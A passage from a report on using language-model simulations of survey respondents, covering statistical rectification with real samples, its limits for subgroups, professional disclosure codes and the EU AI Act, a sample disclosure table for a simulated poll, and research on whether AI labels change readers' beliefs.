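Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 for digital twins answering new questions. At that correlation, 10,000 simulated people add about as much information as 21 real ones. In the example, the best estimate would be about 51.2%, hardly different from the real sample's figure. At a correlation of 0.70, the estimate would be 51.7%, and the simulation would nearly halve the number of interviews the researcher needs.

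Using the full correction (λ = 1) makes the estimate less precise when the simulation is weak. If simulated answers vary as much as real ones, the remaining variance is 2 − 2*r* times the variance without the correction. At a correlation of 0.20 this is 1.6 times, so the 500 people give only as much precision as about 310 would without the correction.

Krsteski and colleagues tested both versions on calorie intake and two Pew questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. They report that before rectification, the four ways of simulating people had average biases of 35% to 86% of the true value, compared with 24% for a baseline without a language model, which used the previous day's diet or random answers. With 100 real answers and the best weight, the simulations' biases fell to between 3% and 5%.

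This result comes mostly from the human data. A random sample of 100 people gives an unbiased estimate by itself, and the average weights on the simulated answers were only 0.05 to 0.3. Adding the simulated answers increased precision by an average of 1% to 7%, depending on the method. The largest gain was 14%, which made a sample of 100 people as precise as a sample of 114 without simulated answers. Using the full correction instead reduced precision by 32% to 43% on average.

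*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports similarly small gains on many more questions. With the best weights, rectification reduced the average squared error by 3.6% on the Twin-2K-500 data, where the best weight was zero for 26 of the 68 questions, and by 1.5% on a large American election survey, where it was zero for 40 of the 133. A simulation that gives everyone the same answer cannot reduce the error, even when that answer is the correct average, because it contains no information about how the sample differs from the population.

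They also used the simulation to decide how many people to ask each question. Their rule makes that number proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after rectification, so a question with four times as much remaining variance as another should go to twice as many people. That variance is unknown before a survey begins, so they trained a model to predict it from past surveys. Together with rectification, this reduced the squared error by about 11% in both datasets, which would let a company interview roughly 11% fewer people. The method needs an archive of old surveys with matching simulations, which a large research firm may have but a first-time client won't.

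### Sharing real answers between training and correction

Researchers can fine-tune a model and then rectify its estimates, but they need answers from different people for each step. A model may memorise the answers it trained on, in which case its errors on those people look close to zero and rectification has nothing to correct. Choi and colleagues had this problem with their 74 participants, and rectification barely changed the fine-tuned models' estimates.

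Krsteski and colleagues tried different ways of dividing 1,000 real answers about diet between training and rectification. Bias was lowest when 200 went to training and the other 800 to rectification. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) derives a rule for this division. It also changes the goal of training to making the model's errors more alike, even if they stay large, because rectification can remove an error that is the same for everyone. For example, if a simulation overstates everyone's rating by exactly one point, a few real answers are enough to correct it.

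Rectification can also make a good simulation worse. Real people in the Korean survey rated the accuracy of false claims at an average of 2.04 on a four-point scale. Rectification improved the worst untrained simulation, moving its average from 1.77 to 2.12, but it moved an almost correct one from 2.02 to 2.11. All four untrained simulations ended up at 2.11 or 2.12, so the corrected figures probably reflected the chance make-up of the 74 people more than anything in the simulations. The researcher couldn't have known which simulation to leave alone without the full survey.

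### What the correction leaves out

Rectification corrects the overall estimate but leaves the individual answers unchanged, so in the example with 10,000 simulated people, 6,200 still support the policy. About 1,000 of them would have to change their answers to match the corrected figure, and the formula doesn't identify which ones. A campaign that reads their reasons or asks them a follow-up question therefore still gets uncorrected responses. Rectification can also correct other statistics, such as the strength of the link between income and support, but each needs its own calculation.

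Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, try to correct individual answers. They ask the model the same question several times and train a separate program to predict the person's real answer from all the replies, the question and the person's profile. This uses information that a single reply lacks, such as how much the replies vary. The method reduced the error for individuals by 71% on a set of school test questions, but by only 24% on Twin-2K-500 and 27% on OpinionQA. Unlike rectification, it has no statistical guarantee that the corrected average is unbiased.

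A correction that makes estimates accurate for a whole population can make them less accurate for a group within it. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to a fine-tuned model's estimates of calorie intake, the error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

The problem is worse for a group that is missing from the human sample. Suppose a simulation overstates support by 10 points among the people surveyed but understates it by 10 among farm workers, none of whom were surveyed. Subtracting 10 points from everyone leaves the estimate for farm workers 20 points too low, and simulating more farm workers does not reduce this error. If the survey had included 25 farm workers, the researcher could correct their estimate separately, but the margin of error would be about 20 points, or 14 if the simulation predicted their answers with a correlation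 of 0.70.

Rectification also works only on quantities. A teacher can't make the patient in a written case less of a stereotype by adding an average difference, and a short story may not even have a correct answer to aim for. Someone has to rewrite the text, and a teacher rewriting a case needs to know what real patients are like.

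## What should be disclosed about simulated opinion

A published percentage looks the same whether it comes from interviews, a simulation or a mixture of the two. Readers depend on the publisher to tell them which, and the word "poll" implies that somebody asked people. Members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) addressed this in June 2026 by amending their *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026).

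Under the new wording, "poll", "survey" and similar terms imply that the data come mainly from human respondents, and researchers should not use them for data created with AI. Heartland Forward's phrase "simulation-based polling methodology" would break this rule, although the nonprofit used it three months before the change. Simulated people also don't count as participants, and a study of public opinion that includes them must identify them as generated.

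### Asking people and predicting their answers

In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, the centre's vice president of methods and innovation, explained why the centre interviews only real people and uses simulations purely for experiments. Some of Kennedy's objections concern accuracy, such as stereotyping and missing disagreement, and might weaken as models improve. Kennedy also objects that polls give people a chance to tell leaders what hardships they face and what they want done, which even an accurate simulation would not give them.

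Ben Recht distinguishes between using polls to measure and using them to forecast. A measurement has to be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast predicts something that hasn't happened yet. Recht (2026) points out in *Frontiers in Making up People* that an election forecaster doesn't need to talk to anyone. Presidential approval, economic growth and incumbency may predict the result well, but a forecast built from them doesn't measure opinion.

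Recht also sees a difficulty for pollsters who claim to measure opinion. They can't collect truly random samples and many people don't respond, so they adjust their results with predictive models. A defender of simulation could reply that every modern poll is partly a model.

Pollsters also use models, but they use them to adjust answers that people gave. Suppose graduates make up 60% of the people who answer a poll but only 40% of the population, and that 70% of graduates and 50% of everyone else support a policy. The raw result is 62%, and weighting the groups to their true sizes changes it to 58%. The adjustment corrects the group sizes, but the 70% and the 50% still come from people's answers. In a simulation, the language model generates those percentages. If graduates turned against the policy last week, a new poll would pick up the change. A simulation would probably miss it unless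 somebody added the news to the prompt, and in Verasight's test, adding recent news made most answers worse.

Some figures are hard to classify as "real" or "synthetic". A pollster might interview 1,000 Americans and use a statistical model to estimate opinion in each of the 435 congressional districts. That is about two interviews per district, so the district figures are mostly predictions. A rectified simulation also mixes human answers with predictions. Reporting how many people answered is therefore more informative than labelling every figure as one or the other.

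Even an accurate simulated poll is a forecast rather than a measurement. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes research, supported by a synthetic data firm, in which results from AI-supported polling could fall within the range produced by ordinary sampling services. That may satisfy a client who only wants a forecast, but the client still needs to know that it is buying a forecast.

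### What professional codes require

Several other bodies have rules on simulated respondents. The International Chamber of Commerce and Esomar, a worldwide association of researchers, publish a joint code, revised in July 2025 (ICC/Esomar, 2025). More than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognise it. In Britain, the Market Research Society's *Guidance on Using AI and Related Technologies* (2023) applies the society's general code to simulated respondents. In the United States, the Insights Association last updated its *Code of Standards and Ethics for Market Research & Data Analytics* (2026) in September. In the same month, ISO (2026) approved a new edition of ISO 20252, an international standard for research companies. More than 400 agencies are certified, according to Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252*.

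| Rules | Who must follow them | What they require about simulated answers | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAPOR | Members | State how AI generated the answers, how many people responded, what tasks AI performed and how researchers checked its work | Private or public censure, suspension or loss of membership |
| ICC/Esomar | Esomar members, and members of associations that adopt the code | Tell clients about synthetic data or personas and the extent of human oversight; tell the public if AI or synthetic data played a significant role | Reprimand, suspension, expulsion, publication, notification to authorities |
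| MRS | Members and company partners | Get the client's consent, explain limitations and identify which results are synthetic | Disciplinary action, including withdrawal of membership |
| Insights Association | Members | State the purpose, technique, model, version and data source, and keep generated data clearly distinct from human data | Private warning, published reprimand, suspension or expulsion |
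| ISO 20252 | Agencies that choose certification | Have policies on AI and automation, and monitor their use | Loss of certification |

The Insights Association is the only one of these bodies that expressly requires disclosure of the name and version of the model that generated the answers. AAPOR's members have to describe how they generated the responses, which a company could do without naming the model. The AAPOR task force (Rothschild and colleagues) provides a longer, voluntary list for studies that others should be able to reproduce, which includes the model's version, the dates of use, the prompts and any known biases. Researchers who use a commercial platform may not know these details, and the task force asks them to say so when they don't.

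None of the codes expressly requires researchers to publish the size of a simulation's errors. AAPOR's rules require a company to explain how researchers validated the output, but the company could truthfully say they compared it with a survey and omit that the two differed by 15 points. The codes also contain general duties to be open about limitations and known biases, so a complaint might succeed, but readers who never see the error have little reason to complain.

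Several rules also protect clients better than the public. Members of the Insights Association must give enough technical detail for outsiders to judge published results, "unless prohibited by legitimate proprietary or contractual restrictions". ICC/Esomar's duty to tell the public depends on whether AI played a "significant role", so a firm that interviews most of its respondents and simulates the rest could argue that the duty doesn't apply. But ICC/Esomar places this duty on clients as well as researchers, so it can still apply when a charity or campaign publishes the results instead of the firm that ran the simulation.

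A comment in the MRS guidance advises against using AI data that can't be traced to a source if there is doubt about where it came from. This could have wider effects than MRS perhaps intended. A strict reading would rule out most silicon samples, because nobody can trace a simulated voter's answer to particular pages in a model's training data. The advice is a recommendation rather than a rule, and MRS is now revising the code behind it. Harding and Corney (2026), in *Research Policy & Standards Webinar*, told members to expect a consultation in late 2026 or early 2027.

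### What happens after a complaint

Anyone can complain to AAPOR about any person or company, member or not. AAPOR can publicly censure non-members but can't expel them. Its procedures allow 45 days just to decide whether a complaint deserves official action, so a simulated poll released a month before an election will usually have had its effect by then. If AAPOR's council decides on private censure, the person who complained learns only that it will take no public action. If the complaint is about missing information and the pollster then supplies it, AAPOR may close the case.

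The ICC/Esomar code is stricter about late corrections, which are desirable but do not excuse a breach. Esomar's *Disciplinary Procedures* (2026) also allow the association to publish cases and notify authorities. For a firm that sells simulated respondents, publicity is probably a greater threat than losing its membership.

These bodies have started to revise their rules more flexibly. AAPOR (2026), for example, announced that it would no longer review its code on a fixed five-year cycle. That seems sensible because language models can change a lot in five years, which is the gap between GPT-3 and the models in Verasight's first test.

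### Publishers, journals and mixed samples

Readers mostly see these figures in the news, and codes for researchers don't bind journalists. FiftyPlusOne leaves simulated polls out of its averages, a policy that is simple to apply when the whole sample is simulated but harder when only part of it is. In March 2026, FiftyPlusOne noted that the survey software company Qualtrics had begun to let clients combine human and synthetic panels on one platform.

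A firm that interviews 600 people, simulates another 400 and announces a poll of 1,000 would be claiming more precision than its interviews support. On an evenly split question, a random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of 3.1 points, but one of 600 has a margin of 4.0. AAPOR's members have to state the number of human responses and make clear that not all the respondents were human. An editor could ask for the same two facts before publishing any poll.

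Rothschild and colleagues advise against reporting the number of simulated respondents. A firm can increase it at almost no cost, and the simulated answers aren't independent. The task force also urges academic journals to make its longer list of disclosures a condition of publication. Journals can enforce this because authors need their approval and reviewers can ask for the prompts.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

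Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act creates legal duties that partly overlap with these codes. In the version adopted in 2024, companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. MRS warns its members that the Act can apply to businesses outside the EU when people use their AI's output in the EU. A 2026 amendment changed parts of the Act's timetable, so the dates that apply to publishers may have changed.

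A table of simulated percentages probably falls outside most of Article 50. The language model generates thousands of short answers, but ordinary software counts them, and any hidden mark on the answers doesn't carry over to the table. Even if a regulator treated the table as generated text, an editor's review could remove the duty to disclose.

If a model wrote an article about the same table and nobody reviewed it, the article would need a disclosure. But readers wouldn't learn from "AI wrote this article" that AI also generated the survey responses. For simulated opinion, the professional codes are more useful than the law, even though their penalties are weaker.

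### A model disclosure

In an invented example, a city is considering closing a shopping street to cars. A research firm asks 5,000 simulated residents and 400 real ones the same question about the closure. The firm could publish the following notice.

| Item | What the firm reports |
|---|---|
| Result | 54% support the closure, with a margin of error of about 4 points. This combines a survey of 400 residents with simulated answers. |
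| Sponsor | The city's association of shop owners paid for the study. |
| Model and date | The model's full name and version, used on 12 October 2026. The complete prompt is in the appendix. |
| Source of the personas | Age, sex, education and neighbourhood come from the census. Car ownership is an estimate from a transport survey. |
| Real people | 400 randomly selected residents, interviewed from 5 to 11 October. |
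| Validation result | 55% of these residents supported the closure, but 65% of their simulated counterparts did. 12% of residents answered "don't know", compared with 1% in the simulation. |
| Largest subgroup error | Among people over 65, simulated support was 58%. Of the 90 interviewed, 41% supported the closure (margin of error: 10 points). |
| Correction | Simulated support was 63% among all 5,000 and 65% among the 400. The firm added half of this difference, −2 points, to the survey's 55%. |

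The last row shows how little the simulation contributed. It moved the survey's result by one point, and the 54% otherwise came almost entirely from the 400 interviews. Without the interviews, the firm would have announced 63%, and it should then have written "none" beside "real people" and "not tested on this question" beside "validation result". A firm that has tested its method only on other questions can report those results, as long as it names the questions.

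Without the subgroup row, the shop owners might assume that their older customers support the closure. The size of the error is uncertain because that group had only 90 interviews, but a 17-point overstatement is too large to explain by chance.

Few readers will study a table of eight rows, and people who quote a poll rarely quote its appendix. The sentence that gives the number therefore also has to disclose the simulation, as in "54% of residents support the closure, according to a survey of 400 people combined with simulated answers." A firm that interviewed nobody could write: "A computer simulation predicts that 63% of residents would support the closure. No residents were asked." The phrase "AI-powered research" would be accurate in both cases, but readers would learn almost nothing from it, since pollsters also use AI to transcribe interviews and sort written answers.

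### Teaching cases and simulated characters

A notice for teaching cases has to cover the whole set, because that is where any bias shows. It should name the model that wrote the cases, the source of the patients' ages, sexes and races, and any group that the teacher deliberately overrepresented. It should give the real rates of the disease and state whether anyone checked the set as a whole. Part of the notice might read: "A language model wrote these 40 patients. Their ages and sexes follow national figures, but we included extra Asian patients so that you could practise recognising the disease in them." Teachers may prefer to show the notice after the exercise, since a list of who usually gets a disease can give away the diagnosis.

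"You are talking to an AI" is enough notice for a customer service bot, but not for a chatbot that plays a person. Museum visitors who talk to a Salvador Dalí chatbot already know it isn't him. They are less likely to know which of its opinions come from Dalí's writings and which the model made up. The museum could mark each reply as quoted, based on documents or invented, and warn visitors that the chatbot may express milder views than Dalí held. A chatbot that plays a typical Republican or Democrat could end the conversation by showing how real members of that party answered the same questions, and how much they disagreed. In Lira Luttges and colleagues' study, the chatbots exaggerated the gap between the parties, and this would have corrected it.

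Codes for researchers cover a related case, where the interviewer is simulated. Both ICC/Esomar and the Insights Association require researchers to tell participants this at the start, although the Insights Association requires it only for chatbots and avatars that people might mistake for a human.

People also need to be told when their answers go into a simulation. Courtright points out in *Code in Action* that someone who took part in an ordinary survey may not expect their answers to help build simulated respondents, and advises researchers to check whether the original consent covers this. MRS requires consent before researchers use anyone's personal data to create synthetic data models. The issue is most pressing for digital twins, because a twin can keep answering questions that the real person never agreed to answer.

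### Whether labels change what readers believe

Experiments on AI labels have had mixed results. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, even if it was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Many participants assumed AI had written the article without human help, so a label that explained what the AI had done might have caused less distrust.

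Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found no such effect on persuasion. About 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments for policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average, and the labels made no clear difference, although almost everyone believed them. This makes sense because readers can judge an argument for themselves, whoever wrote it. They can judge a poll figure only by its source, so a label should matter more there. But neither experiment used poll results, and readers might remember the number and forget the label.

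Labelling some items can make unlabelled ones look more reliable. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that false headlines without a fact-checker's warning seemed more accurate to people who had seen warnings on other headlines. They called this the implied truth effect. If honest firms label their simulations and dishonest ones don't, readers may trust an unlabelled simulation as a poll of real people.

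Labels also get lost when others repeat a figure, as Axios did with Heartland Forward's 88%. Chatbots can easily miss a notice on a pollster's own website when they take its figures from sites that list polls, as they did with Wedgewood's. Those sites could prevent some of this by recording the number of human respondents next to each result, where journalists and chatbots would find it.
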